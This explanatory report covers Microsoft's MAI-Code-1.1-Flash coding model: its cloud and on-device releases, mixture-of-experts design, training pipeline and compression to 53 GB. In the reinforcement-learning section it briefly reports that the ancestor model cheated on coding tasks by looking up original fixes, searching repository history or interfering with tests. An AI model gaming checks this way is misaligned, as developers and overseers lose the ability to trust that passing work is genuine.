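# MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on the PC: Microsoft's local AI coding model of October 2026

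## What Microsoft announced and what has shipped since

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a Microsoft language model for programming. Since August 2026, developers have used it through GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, with the model running in Microsoft's data centres. On October 7, 2026, Microsoft announced a compressed 53 GB version that people can download and run on a PC with enough memory.

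Some of the press coverage was vaguer about what this was. In South Korea, the summary under the headline of *깃허브 코파일럿, 윈도우서 로컬 모델 쓴다…기기용이 터미널 평가서 클라우드판 앞질렀다* (송, 2026) described a "local coding model" that had shrunk by 80%. In the American trade press, *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026) gave the same 80% reduction but named the model as "MAI Code 1.1 Flash". Both clearly refer to that model, because Microsoft made the announcement on the model's existing web page, *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (Microsoft, 2026). On October 7 the company added four bullet points about on-device hardware to the top of the page, above the text about the version in Copilot. Microsoft did not give the local version a separate name, and it spells the model's name sometimes with hyphens and sometimes without. The two versions behave differently and are easy to confuse,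 so it helps to call them the cloud version and the on-device version.

### Coding agents and local models

A coding agent is software that works through a programming task over many steps, whereas older assistants mostly suggested the next few lines. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) demonstrates one such task with the on-device version. When the user asks for a clean-up, Copilot searches the whole codebase for unused code, unneeded dependencies and obsolete feature flags, looks into each finding, and presents a plan.

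The model itself only takes in text (and, in this case, images) and produces text. The harness, the software around the model that gives it files, tools and instructions, does everything else. It sends the model the developer's request and a list of available tools. The model might then output a request to open a file or run the tests. The harness does that, adds the result to the running text, and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a finished answer.

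GitHub Copilot is the harness here, and it fits the model closely because Microsoft trained the model directly with it, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026). The model and harness are still separable. A preview feature in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets developers run several models and harnesses on one task and compare the results, according to GitHub's release notes of October 28 (2026).

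When a model runs locally, the developer's own machine does the model's computation. Much of the harness may run there already, since Copilot in a terminal reads files on the PC whichever model it uses. With a cloud model, though, Copilot sends text to a data centre at every turn of the cycle. Those exchanges stay on the PC with a local model, which the developer downloads once and loads into memory. In *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, Meswani (2026) makes Microsoft's general case for this, using a different model connected to Copilot: the code and its context stay on the machine, costs are predictable, and work can go on without a connection. However, as 송 pointed out, choosing a local model in Copilot is not the same as going offline.

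Models handle text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. Speed is given in tokens per second, and cloud services usually charge by the token. Microsoft offers the on-device version with zero inference charges for local model calls, meaning users pay no fee for the tokens their PC processes, though they still pay for the PC and its electricity.

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash has 138 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training. It uses about 5 billion of them for any one token, which keeps the amount of arithmetic low. But all 138 billion have to be in memory, or at least somewhere the machine can read them quickly, so the total determines whether the model fits on a machine.

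The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, in this case 256K, or roughly 262,000. An agent fills it quickly because the instructions, the files it has opened, the test results and its own earlier output all count. A long context also needs memory in addition to what the weights use. When the model runs on a PC instead of in a data centre, the user has to provide that memory rather than Microsoft, and one of the first people to try the model ran into this problem.

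### From the first model to the second generation

Microsoft went from its first in-house coding model to a downloadable one in about four months. It introduced MAI-Code-1-Flash on June 2 at Build, its annual developer conference, and immediately added it to every tier of GitHub Copilot, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026). Tech Times gave its size as 5 billion parameters, while Microsoft's *MAI Code 1 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists 137 billion. The smaller figure is almost certainly the number of active parameters, those used for a single token. Readers who took it as the total would have expected the model to fit on an ordinary laptop.

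Version 1.1 followed on August 11. It accepts images as well as text, which the June model did not. GitHub began rolling it out in ten places where people use Copilot, including the GitHub Copilot app, the command-line tool Copilot CLI, Visual Studio Code and several other editors. Subscribers on paid plans could select it by hand. Free and student users got it only when Copilot's automatic selection chose it, and in companies an administrator had to switch it on first. Microsoft also lists the cloud version in the catalogue of its AI platform, Microsoft Foundry, where Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) gives the version date as August 11.

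Microsoft announced the on-device version eight weeks later, on October 7. Engineering details followed on November 4 in Vijayan's post, which explains how the weights were reduced from 276 GB to 53 GB and gives a speed measurement on one of the new PCs.

On November 17 GitHub (2026) announced MAI Code 2, for complex work such as deep debugging and changes across many files, and MAI Code 2 Flash, a lighter model for everyday edits. So within six weeks of its announcement, the on-device version was a generation behind Microsoft's newest coding models in Copilot. That may not matter much for routine edits, but comparisons of local and cloud models from early October no longer describe the choice a Copilot user has.

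### The October 7 event

Microsoft made the announcement alongside a Windows and Surface event at Dogpatch Studios in San Francisco. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented Windows as a system for "hybrid intelligence", which Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*, explains as a mix of AI in the cloud and AI on the PC. The company's blog post of the same day, reproduced on a Windows forum as *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, says that agents run locally when that makes sense and use the cloud when they need to. Nadella also played down the importance of the model alone. Herrera quotes him as saying, "Just having the [AI] model doesn't do much for anything." His point was that Microsoft was bringing models, software and devices together.

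A coding model that runs on the PC suits that pitch well. It was one of five announcements that the company linked from its press page, Microsoft's *Windows and Surface October 2026 news* (2026). Another was a post on how Copilot would use local models, in which Nikoletich and Schaefer (2026), in *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot*, set out a plan for Copilot to choose between the PC and the cloud by itself. (Much of the event concerned a different Copilot, the general assistant in Windows. Its hybrid features had a looser schedule, "in the coming months" according to Millward.)

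Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, joined Nadella on stage. Huang was there because Nvidia makes RTX Spark, the chip in the new machines. The chip is useful for running large models locally because its main processor and graphics processor share up to 128 GB of unified memory. In most PCs with a separate graphics card, the card has its own, much smaller memory, which cannot hold a 53 GB model.

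Microsoft launched two machines of its own with the chip. The Surface Laptop Ultra, from $2,599, was due to ship on October 16, and the $5,999 Surface RTX Spark Dev Box was due to reach US customers from November. ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI also had RTX Spark PCs on pre-order. The laptop's cheapest version has too little memory for this model. It comes with 24 GB, less than half of what the weights alone take up, and the 128 GB configuration costs $5,899.99, according to 智东西's *首款RTX Spark电脑，开卖！可跑1200亿参数大模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch.

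### What Microsoft promised, and what arrived

In its October 7 update, Microsoft wrote that the model "is available to download and run locally" and recommended more than 120 GB of RAM for best performance. It also said that experimental access would come to the GitHub Copilot app, Copilot CLI and Visual Studio Code by the end of the month. Because Microsoft promised only experimental access, it is fair to judge the result by that standard.

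The best evidence that the model has reached users is a November 4 blog post by a developer, El Bruno (2026). *Local AI in GitHub Copilot* describes running the model in the Copilot desktop app, where it appeared in the settings under "Model providers" and then "Windows ML". The computer had four older Nvidia T4 graphics cards with 16 GB each and hundreds of gigabytes of ordinary RAM, and was not one of the new RTX Spark machines.

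The app could not find llama-server, a program from the open-source project llama.cpp that loads a model and answers requests, so El Bruno had to install it and tell the app where it was. The model then ran out of memory because the app had set the context to its full length, which did not fit in the graphics cards' remaining memory. With a shorter context and some other changes to memory settings, the model started and answered a greeting after 95 seconds. El Bruno presents this as a working setup and says explicitly that it is not a speed test.

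This report shows that the app had the model by November 4 at the latest, so Microsoft either met its deadline there or missed it by a few days. Access was not restricted to the new PCs, although Nikoletich and Schaefer had presented local coding in Copilot as a feature of RTX Spark machines. El Bruno's computer had well over 120 GB of RAM but still failed at first, because its RAM and graphics memory were separate. The memory recommendation therefore makes most sense for machines with unified memory, which Microsoft's bullet point does not mention.

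The promise is unconfirmed for both Visual Studio Code and Copilot CLI. GitHub published long release notes for Copilot in Visual Studio Code on October 28, three days before the deadline, and none of the headings concerns a local model. The feature may have arrived later or without a heading. 송 reported that Copilot CLI can detect models served through Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, but this is a general route for local models and does not show that Microsoft delivered this one. The caption of Vijayan's demonstration places the model in "GitHub Copilot" without naming the client, so it does not confirm delivery in either tool. Finding MAI-Code-1.1-Flash in either tool's model menu would not confirm it either, because the cloud version has been in both since August.

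El Bruno points to Microsoft's MAI-Code repository on GitHub and describes it as the official place for model releases, updates and feedback. Microsoft's wording dates the download to October 7, but there is no independent confirmation that the files were there that day. El Bruno's post also doesn't make clear whether the app fetched the weights from that repository.

The licence is the least settled point, and for some users the most important. The August model card ties use of the model to the terms of the product it comes in. Those are GitHub's customer agreement or terms of service for people who buy through GitHub, and Microsoft's product terms for people who buy through Microsoft. The card describes the intended use as commercial use "within GitHub Copilot and its supported clients". These terms suit a cloud service, but they leave open whether someone who downloads the weights may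 use them with a different harness, modify them or redistribute them.

Microsoft published the card eight weeks before the on-device version and said in it that later integrations might come under different terms. Even in August the card was not fully accurate, since it listed Copilot CLI support as planned for later when GitHub's notice already included the CLI. A separate licence may well accompany the files, but Microsoft named none in its October 7 update. The model is downloadable, but it is "open", in the sense that anyone may reuse and adapt the weights, only if a licence permits that. A company planning to use the files outside Copilot would need to find such a licence first.

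## How the model is built and trained

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Some of the feed-forward layers are sparse mixtures of experts, according to Microsoft's August model card. This is why the model uses so few of its parameters for any one token.

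### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

An ordinary feed-forward layer is a single network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, the experts, and runs only a few of them for any one token:

1. A token arrives as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. A small network, the gate, uses *x* to compute a score for every expert.
3. The layer selects the *k* experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
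4. Each selected expert processes *x* and produces an output.
5. The layer multiplies each output by a weight based on that expert's score, and adds up the results.

As a formula, with the sum running over the *k* selected experts:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ᵢ(*x*)

*E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. If the gate selects two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 0.7 times the first output plus 0.3 times the second. The next mixture layer has its own gate and its own experts, so the choice starts afresh there. Nobody assigns one expert to Python and another to testing; the gate learns during training which tokens to send where. (Engineers often call the gate a router. It has nothing to do with the router in Copilot, which picks a whole model.)

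Microsoft has not published the number of layers or experts in the coding model. The best guide is its ancestor MAI-Thinking-1, a much larger reasoning model from Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division. The report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a design in which mixture layers alternate with ordinary feed-forward layers. Each mixture layer has 512 experts and runs 8 of them per token. It also shrinks *x* to about half its length before the experts process it and expands the result afterwards, which reduces the computation the experts need.

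The technical report lists several sizes for this design, but none matches the coding model. The nearest are a 36-layer version with 100 billion parameters (4.0 billion active) and a 42-layer version with 159 billion (6.1 billion active). There is no size between them because the number of layers has to be a multiple of six, so Microsoft must have departed from the standard recipe somewhere. However, about 3.6% of the parameters are active in both the coding model and MAI-Thinking-1, so eight experts out of 512 is a reasonable guess for the coding model.

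### 138 billion parameters to store, 5 billion to run

A common rule of thumb is that a model does two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. With 5 billion active parameters, that makes about 10 billion operations. An ordinary model with 138 billion parameters would need about 276 billion. (Attention over a long context adds to both figures.)

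The memory requirement does not fall in the same way, because all the experts have to be quickly accessible. The gate selects experts only when a token reaches its layer, and the next token may need different ones. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 138 billion parameters take up 276 GB, which is the starting size Vijayan gives.

The 159-billion-parameter relative has 512 experts in each of its 21 mixture layers. Its published dimensions imply about 14.5 million parameters per expert, so the experts hold about 155 billion of the 159 billion parameters. Only 2.4 billion of those are used for any given token. Most of the other active parameters are in the attention and ordinary feed-forward layers, which run for every token.

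Leaving rarely used experts on disk would help a PC, but training makes such experts less likely because Microsoft AI added a penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts. If the gate picked 8 of 512 experts evenly and independently for each token, the chance that a particular expert had still not run after 300 tokens, perhaps thirty lines of code, would be (1 − 8/512)³⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Real text is less random than this, and Microsoft AI also found that training on a narrow domain can make expert use very uneven. A coding session may well rely on some experts more than others, but Microsoft has published no usage figures that would show which experts a PC could do without.

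The design suits a data centre better than a PC, because one copy of the weights serves many people at once, and an expert that one person's token skips can process someone else's. Microsoft AI also found that increasing the number of experts from 256 to 1,024, with eight active throughout, kept improving the results for a given amount of training computation. That is a reason to build models with even more experts, which would suit a single-user PC even less. Microsoft addressed the problem with quantization, which keeps all the parameters but stores each one in fewer bits.

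### From MAI-Thinking-1 to a coding model

MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft AI first trained its base model to predict the next token across 30 trillion tokens of text, more than half of it code. A second phase, mid-training, used another 3.55 trillion tokens with more emphasis on science and mathematics, and extended the context window to 256K.

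The coding model starts from what Microsoft calls a "compressed 5B-active-parameter mid-training checkpoint" of MAI-Thinking-1, a checkpoint being a saved copy of a model's weights. Because this checkpoint comes from mid-training, it predates the reinforcement learning that taught MAI-Thinking-1 to reason at length, so the coding model needed its own training to do that.

Microsoft has not explained how it compressed the checkpoint, which is a different step from the later reduction to 53 GB. One clue is that Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) lists "Mid-training RKLD synthetic data" among the synthetic datasets. RKLD probably stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's. Developers often use it to train a small model to imitate a larger one. If so, Microsoft probably trained the smaller model to imitate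 one of its larger ones.

The model card then describes three stages. The first was light supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce good examples. It was meant to make the model follow instructions and formats reliably, which matters because a harness cannot carry out a garbled tool request. In the second, Microsoft trained the model on about 2 million synthetic agentic tasks (artificially generated jobs with many steps), moving from simpler to more complex ones. The third was reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments.

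In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the choices behind better attempts more likely. The exact recipe for the coding model is unpublished, but the one for MAI-Thinking-1 is public. Microsoft AI typically had the model try each problem 128 times and compared every score with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

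Suppose 32 of the 128 attempts pass and earn 1 point, and the rest earn 0. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for those in the failed ones. If nearly all attempts pass or nearly all fail, there is little to compare, so the team dropped problems with a pass rate below 10% or above 80%.

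In this kind of training, an environment is a task with everything needed to attempt and grade it. For MAI-Thinking-1's programming tasks, that was an isolated container with a real code repository, a description of the problem and a set of hidden tests. A solution had to make failing tests pass without breaking tests that already passed. The team started from 102 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and kept 4.87 million that had linked issue reports and changed both code and tests. An AI agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of them, and 265,617 passed all the checks.

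The model cheated by looking up the original fix online, searching the repository's history for it, or interfering with the tests. The team restricted internet access, removed later commits and restored the test files before grading, but acknowledged that some ways to tamper remained.

That pool was large enough to supply the coding model's 150,000 environments, but Microsoft has not said whether it did. The number is also uncertain, because Microsoft's announcement of version 1.1 mentioned "more than hundreds of thousands" of environments. The August card repeats the 150,000 figure and nearly the same training description from the June card for version 1, so Microsoft may not have updated it. The safer figure is more than 150,000.

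It is also unclear how much new training went into version 1.1. Microsoft lists version 1, the June model, as a dependency of version 1.1, yet the model card describes the whole process as starting from the MAI-Thinking-1 checkpoint. Microsoft may have continued training version 1, or it may have run the same process again with some material from the first run.

### Training inside the Copilot harness

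The model trains in Copilot's harness, so it practises with Copilot's own tools, writes its requests in the format Copilot expects, and gets results back as Copilot returns them. If it searches badly, never finds the right file and fails the tests, training makes that whole sequence less likely. MAI-Thinking-1, by contrast, learned software engineering with only a command line and a simple text editor.

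Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) gives a practical reason for training and testing the model in the same setting where developers use it, which is that improvements in the laboratory are then more likely to reach them. During training, the team also tested versions of the model on tasks adapted from real Copilot use. For version 1.1, Microsoft concentrated on command-line and .NET work after feedback from developers.

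The model may therefore do worse in another harness. Microsoft has not published a comparison across harnesses for version 1.1, but its work on Excel is relevant. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes how the division gave its first coding model more reinforcement learning in a spreadsheet environment. According to the post, user feedback then put the resulting model on a par with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the most common Excel tasks. So the model's skills can carry over to quite different work, at least after further training with the new tools. Someone who connects the downloaded model to another coding harness would normally skip that training, and would have to test how much it matters.

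### Adaptive solution length

Microsoft also trained the model to write less on simple requests and reason for longer on difficult ones. Microsoft calls this adaptive solution length control. The model adjusts how much work it does based on the task, so the user does not have to set anything.

Microsoft has not published the method for the coding model. In training MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI subtracted a penalty from the score of each attempt:

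penalty = 0.25 × pass rate × (length ÷ maximum length)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. An answer that uses a quarter of the maximum length loses 0.05 points on a problem with an 80% pass rate, but only about 0.006 points on one with a 10% pass rate. Once the model is in use, it has no pass rates to work from, so it has to rely on what easy and hard problems looked like in training and can misjudge a request that looks simple but isn't. The team dropped the penalty in the final stage of training, when it allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens.

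Token counts from the two coding models are consistent with this sort of control. Between version 1 and version 1.1, average tokens per task fell from 10,800 to 8,600 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real software issues. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the average rose from 14,200 to 17,000, and the pass rate also rose. These are averages over whole benchmarks, so they cannot show whether the model judges individual tasks well.

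Microsoft's best-known figure, "up to 60% fewer tokens", compares version 1 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. It depends on a June measurement of 27,300 tokens for Haiku. In August Microsoft reported 20,900 tokens for Haiku on the same benchmark, which would make the reduction about 48%. That is still a large difference, and on a PC it would shorten the wait because the machine generates every token itself.

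### Image input

Version 1.1 accepts images, including screenshots, diagrams and designs. A developer could give it a picture of a web page and ask for the code to build it, or show it a faulty layout that would be tedious to describe. MAI-Thinking-1 accepts only text, so Microsoft must have added image input later. Microsoft AI used fewer than a million images, mainly of software interfaces, and describes them as part of the data for the later training stages.

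The total parameter count rose from 137 billion to 138 billion between the versions. The increase may come from an image-processing component or from rounding. In its October 7 update, Microsoft promised the full context window on the PC but did not mention images, so buyers who need image input should check that the on-device version supports it.

### Training data and the claim about distillation

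In June, Microsoft AI wrote that it had trained the first coding model "without distillation from third-party models". Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, usually to pass on the abilities of a stronger one. The division says this is quicker but produces a model that is harder to steer and less robust in long reinforcement learning.

The August data summary has a narrower version of the claim for 1.1: Microsoft used no publicly available general-purpose AI models to create synthetic outputs "for direct training". It did train directly on outputs from its own models, including internal checkpoints of MAI-Thinking-1. Other companies' models had some part in the wider process. For example, the MAI-Thinking-1 team used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find near-duplicate documents, which is not distillation. In the later stages, Microsoft also used open-source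 coding datasets, which it does not name. Such datasets can contain text from other companies' models. The claim is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it from what Microsoft has published.

The summary gives a fair amount of detail about the types of training data but much less about particular sources. The training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens and includes public GitHub repositories, Wikipedia, the web archive Common Crawl and pages that Microsoft's Bingbot crawler collected between February 2024 and December 2025. Microsoft also licensed private data under confidential agreements. It says that its crawler respected paywalls and website opt-outs, and confirms that the data includes copyrighted material.

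Microsoft also took prompts and their context from Copilot users on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans who had not opted out. It used them as starting points for reinforcement learning and to train an internal model that scores answers. Microsoft filtered out identifying information, images and records of tool use, and did not use Copilot's logged answers as examples for the model to copy.

The coding model's card gives a pre-training cut-off of December 2025, while Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives July 2025 for the ancestor. The technical report explains some of the gap, because it dates each source separately: June 2025 for public GitHub code, September for web pages and December for PDFs from the web. The June date probably matters most to programmers. Microsoft collected some later data for the coding model, up to July 2026, but most of the code it learned from may be older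 than the December cut-off suggests. If a project depends on a library that changed after mid-2025, it would be sensible to give the model the current documentation.

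## Shrinking the model from 276 GB to 53 GB

To fit the model on a PC, Microsoft quantized its weights from 16 bits each, which allow 65,536 different values, to roughly 3 bits, which allow eight. Each stored weight is therefore only a rough approximation of the original.

### Rounding a group of weights

Eight values would be far too few to cover every weight in the model. Quantization therefore works on small groups, often of 32 to 128 weights, and gives each group its own set of levels. A simple method has four steps:

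1. Find the smallest and largest weights in the group.
2. Divide the range between them into equal steps. With *b* bits there are 2ᵇ levels, and so 2ᵇ − 1 steps.
3. Replace each weight with the number of the nearest level. Store these numbers along with the size of a step (the scale) and the smallest weight (the offset).
4. When the model runs, turn each number back into an approximate weight and calculate with that.

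As formulas, for a weight *w*, its stored number *q* and the rebuilt weight *ŵ*:

*s* = (max − min) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)

*q* = round((*w* − min) ÷ *s*)

*ŵ* = min + *s* · *q*

Suppose eight weights ranging from −0.30 to 0.40 are stored at 3 bits. The range of 0.70 is divided into seven steps, so the scale is 0.10.

| Original weight | Stored number | Rebuilt weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
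| −0.21 | 1 | −0.20 | +0.01 |
| −0.08 | 2 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.02 | 3 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 0.12 | 4 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.19 | 5 | 0.20 | +0.01 |
| 0.40 | 7 | 0.40 | 0 |

The fourth and fifth weights had opposite signs and are now identical. No error can exceed half a step, or 0.05. With 2 bits, the same group would have only four levels, 0.23 apart, and the largest error would rise from 0.04 to about 0.11.

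One unusually large weight can make the rest of its group less precise. If the last weight were 1.10 instead of 0.40, the scale would double to 0.20. The other seven weights would then fall on just three levels, and four of the eight levels would go unused. Small groups limit this loss of precision because an outlier affects only the weights in its own group.

But small groups take up more space, because each group needs its own scale and offset. The eight stored numbers take 24 bits, down from 128 bits for the original weights. A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset would add another 32 bits, bringing the average to 7 bits per weight. In a group of 64, the scale and offset would add only half a bit per weight.

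The levels do not have to be evenly spaced either. Some methods store references to a codebook, which is a table of typical values. *MC#* (2025), a paper on compressing mixture-of-experts models, describes this approach as more precise.

### What 53 GB allows

The original 276 GB corresponds to 16 bits per weight. For the compressed file, the average is:

53 billion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 138 billion weights ≈ 3.1 bits per weight

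Microsoft cut the model's size by 81%, from 276 GB to 53 GB. Its October 7 update describes this as "3-bit quantization". At exactly 3 bits per weight, the stored numbers alone would take up 51.75 GB, leaving only about 1.25 GB for the scales, any offsets, and any weights that Microsoft stored more precisely.

This leaves very little room for overhead. Half a bit per weight would add 8.6 GB, and even a compact format, with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights and no offset, would add 2.2 GB. So either some weights have fewer than 3 bits, or the scales take up less space than that, or the 53 GB is in binary units. Many programs write "GB" for 1,073,741,824 bytes instead of a billion. In those units, 53 GB is about 57 billion bytes, or 3.3 bits per weight. The 276 GB figure is clearly decimal, so Microsoft would have to have mixed the two units, which is an easy mistake to make. El Bruno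 gives the model's size as 52 GB, and the difference could come from rounding or units. The average is probably somewhere between 3.0 and 3.3 bits.

### Which weights get more bits

Vijayan calls the 53 GB file a "mixed-precision checkpoint", meaning some weights have more bits than others. This works particularly well in a mixture-of-experts model because the experts hold nearly all the weights, so storing everything else more precisely adds little to the file size.

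A community build of another model shows how the average comes about. *Ling-3.0-Flash-4.6bpw-MLX* is a version of Ling-3.0-Flash for Apple computers, reduced from about 237 GB to 67 GB. The experts, with about 97% of the parameters, have 4 bits per weight. Attention, the gates and a few other parts have 8. The groups contain 64 weights, so a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset would add half a bit throughout:

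0.97 × 4.5 + 0.03 × 8.5 ≈ 4.6 bits per weight

That matches the average in the build's name.

MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model with about a trillion parameters, goes further and keeps everything outside the experts at its original precision. According to the model's page on FriendliAI, a model-hosting service, experts tolerate quantization best, while converting the whole model to 4 bits tends to harm complex reasoning and code. Attention runs for every token, so an error there affects all of the model's work, and a small error in a gate can change which experts a token goes to.

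Microsoft had less room for this. If the coding model has the same proportions as its 159-billion-parameter relative, about 134 billion of its weights are in the experts and 4 billion are elsewhere. Storing those 4 billion at 8 bits would take 4 GB and leave 49 GB for the experts, or 2.9 bits per weight including the scales. Storing them at 16 bits would leave 2.7 bits per weight for the experts. If the 53 GB is in binary units, these figures become 3.2 and 2.9. So if Microsoft stored the other weights at higher precision, as is usual, the experts average about 3 bits or slightly less. Any expert stored at 4 bits would then require others at 2.

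### How calibration guides the choice

Vijayan says that preserving quality at low precision requires both careful calibration and mixed precision. In calibration, developers run the original model on sample text and record the numbers that enter each layer. They can then measure how much rounding the weights changes each layer's output, which matters more than how much the weights themselves change.

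For example, suppose rounding shifts a weight by 0.04. If the weight's input is 0.1, the layer's output changes by 0.004, which is probably harmless, but if the input is usually around 10, the output changes by 0.4. A calibrated method can round weights that usually get large inputs more carefully, adjust other weights to compensate, or give that part of the model more bits.

One build on FriendliAI used this to choose the number of bits for each weight matrix. Its makers used 1,426 prompts totaling 1,081,027 tokens, including code in several languages, worked mathematics and examples of tool calls. They first encoded every matrix at 2 bits, then gave each a score that combined how much the rounding disturbed its output with how heavily the gate relied on the matrix's expert for the sample text. They encoded the highest-scoring matrices again at 3 bits, within a fixed budget. After compressing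 each layer, they ran the sample text through it before moving on to the next, so that later layers were calibrated on the slightly wrong inputs they would get in practice.

That procedure produces an average between 2 and 3 bits, so it illustrates how Microsoft could have allocated a similar number of bits per weight, though it isn't evidence that Microsoft did it this way. The Ling build, by contrast, used no calibration. Its maker rounded each weight to the nearest level, which does less harm at 4 bits than at 3 because there are twice as many levels.

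The sample text also matters. If it contains only finished source code, the measurements will miss much of what a coding agent processes, such as error messages, test results and tool requests.

### How much quality is lost

Small rounding errors add up. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* gives the example of storing 3.2 as 3, an error of 0.2, and explains how such errors accumulate across a model's layers during training. Something similar happens when a finished model runs, because each layer works on the output of the one before. *ProQuant* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that ignore how errors carry from layer to layer underestimate the damage at extremely low precision.

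In published results, quality starts to fall quickly near 3 bits per weight. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Large Language Models* (2025) compressed code models of up to 34 billion parameters to as few as 2 bits. It found 4 bits to be the practical limit, which saved 70% of memory on average. Microsoft's reduction is larger, at 81%, but the study's models were much smaller and methods have improved since.

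The evidence on mixture-of-experts models is more encouraging for Microsoft. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tested Mixtral, an older family of open models, and found that it performed almost as well as before with 3 bits for every expert, but significantly worse with 2. Averaging 2.7 bits instead of 3 may therefore matter more than it seems, depending on which experts drop to 2.

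Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models, has more recent figures. Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* covers a coding and agent model with 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Dividing each file's size by the number of parameters gives its actual average:

| Unsloth's label | File size | Average bits per weight | Top-1 accuracy, all categories | Top-1 accuracy, coding |
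|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 129.4 GB | 2.4 | about 89.9% | – |
| 2-bit | 143.9 GB | 2.7 | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| 4-bit | 249.4 GB | 4.7 | 98.0% | 97.6% |

Top-1 accuracy here probably means how often the compressed model's most likely next token matches the original's. The labels are loose, since the "1-bit" file has more than 2 bits per weight. The on-device version averages 3.1 bits per weight, which puts it between the 2-bit and 4-bit files, nearer the 2-bit one.

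MAI-Code-1.1-Flash averaged 8,600 tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified. Over that many tokens, the 2-bit version's 91.2% agreement rate would mean about 760 places where the compressed and full-precision models preferred different tokens, against about 210 at the 4-bit rate. Most of these differences would be harmless, such as another variable name or a differently worded comment. Some might send the agent to the wrong file, although it can often recover when a test fails. Token agreement is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks a model will complete. Developers have to run whole tasks to measure that, and Microsoft reports comparable scores for the compressed and full-precision versions on two benchmarks.

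Unsloth's percentages also understate the total loss from 16 bits, because they compare each file with MiniMax's release, which already stored the experts at 4 bits. Unsloth's exact copy of that release is 259.1 GB. The 4-bit file in the table is only 4% smaller, but if top-1 accuracy means what it seems to, its most likely token differs from the release's about 2% of the time.

### Experts that calibration rarely reaches

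Each expert processes only part of the calibration text. If the coding model runs 8 of its 512 experts for each token, as its ancestor does, the average expert processes one token in 64. With a calibration set of 1.08 million tokens, that would be about 17,000 tokens per expert on average. An expert that the gate selects a hundred times less often would process about 170, which is very little data for deciding how to round millions of weights.

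*Dynamic Expert Quantization for Scalable Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2025) found this kind of imbalance. A few "hot" experts did much of the work while most were rarely active, and calibration data can favour the busy ones. The hot set also changes with the type of work. A compressed model might therefore do well on code like its calibration data but worse on an unusual language, without the difference being visible in its average score.

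One remedy is to choose the sample text so that every expert gets a fair share of it. MoEQuant, a 2025 method that *GEMQ* (2026) lists among earlier work, does this through what it calls expert-balanced sampling. Another remedy is to set the number of bits separately for each expert, as *GEMQ* does across the whole model.

Researchers disagree about which experts should get the extra bits. An established method called PMQ measures each expert's error at each precision, then weights it by how often and how strongly the gate selects that expert, so heavily used experts tend to get more bits. This makes sense if the aim is to reduce the average error. *MC#* supports the approach with its finding that many of Mixtral's experts mattered little or were inactive.

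*Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts* does the reverse and gives more bits to the rarely used experts. A possible reason is that a rare expert may handle something no other expert can, so its errors are uncommon but serious. The method ranks experts by the size of their weights in the gate, so it needs no calibration run to assign the bits. PMQ needed 350 GB of graphics memory and 6,000 seconds to assign them for Mixtral-8x22B, which is about as large as Microsoft's model. The compressed model also runs faster than PMQ's at the same average precision, because its most used experts are the smallest.

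The 6,000 seconds matter little to a company that compresses a model once and distributes it widely. The speed gain matters more on a PC. It is harder to tell from Mixtral whether protecting rare experts also gives better code. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and runs two for each token, so each expert sees a quarter of the calibration text on average. A model with 512 experts would have many more rare ones to protect and much less data about each.

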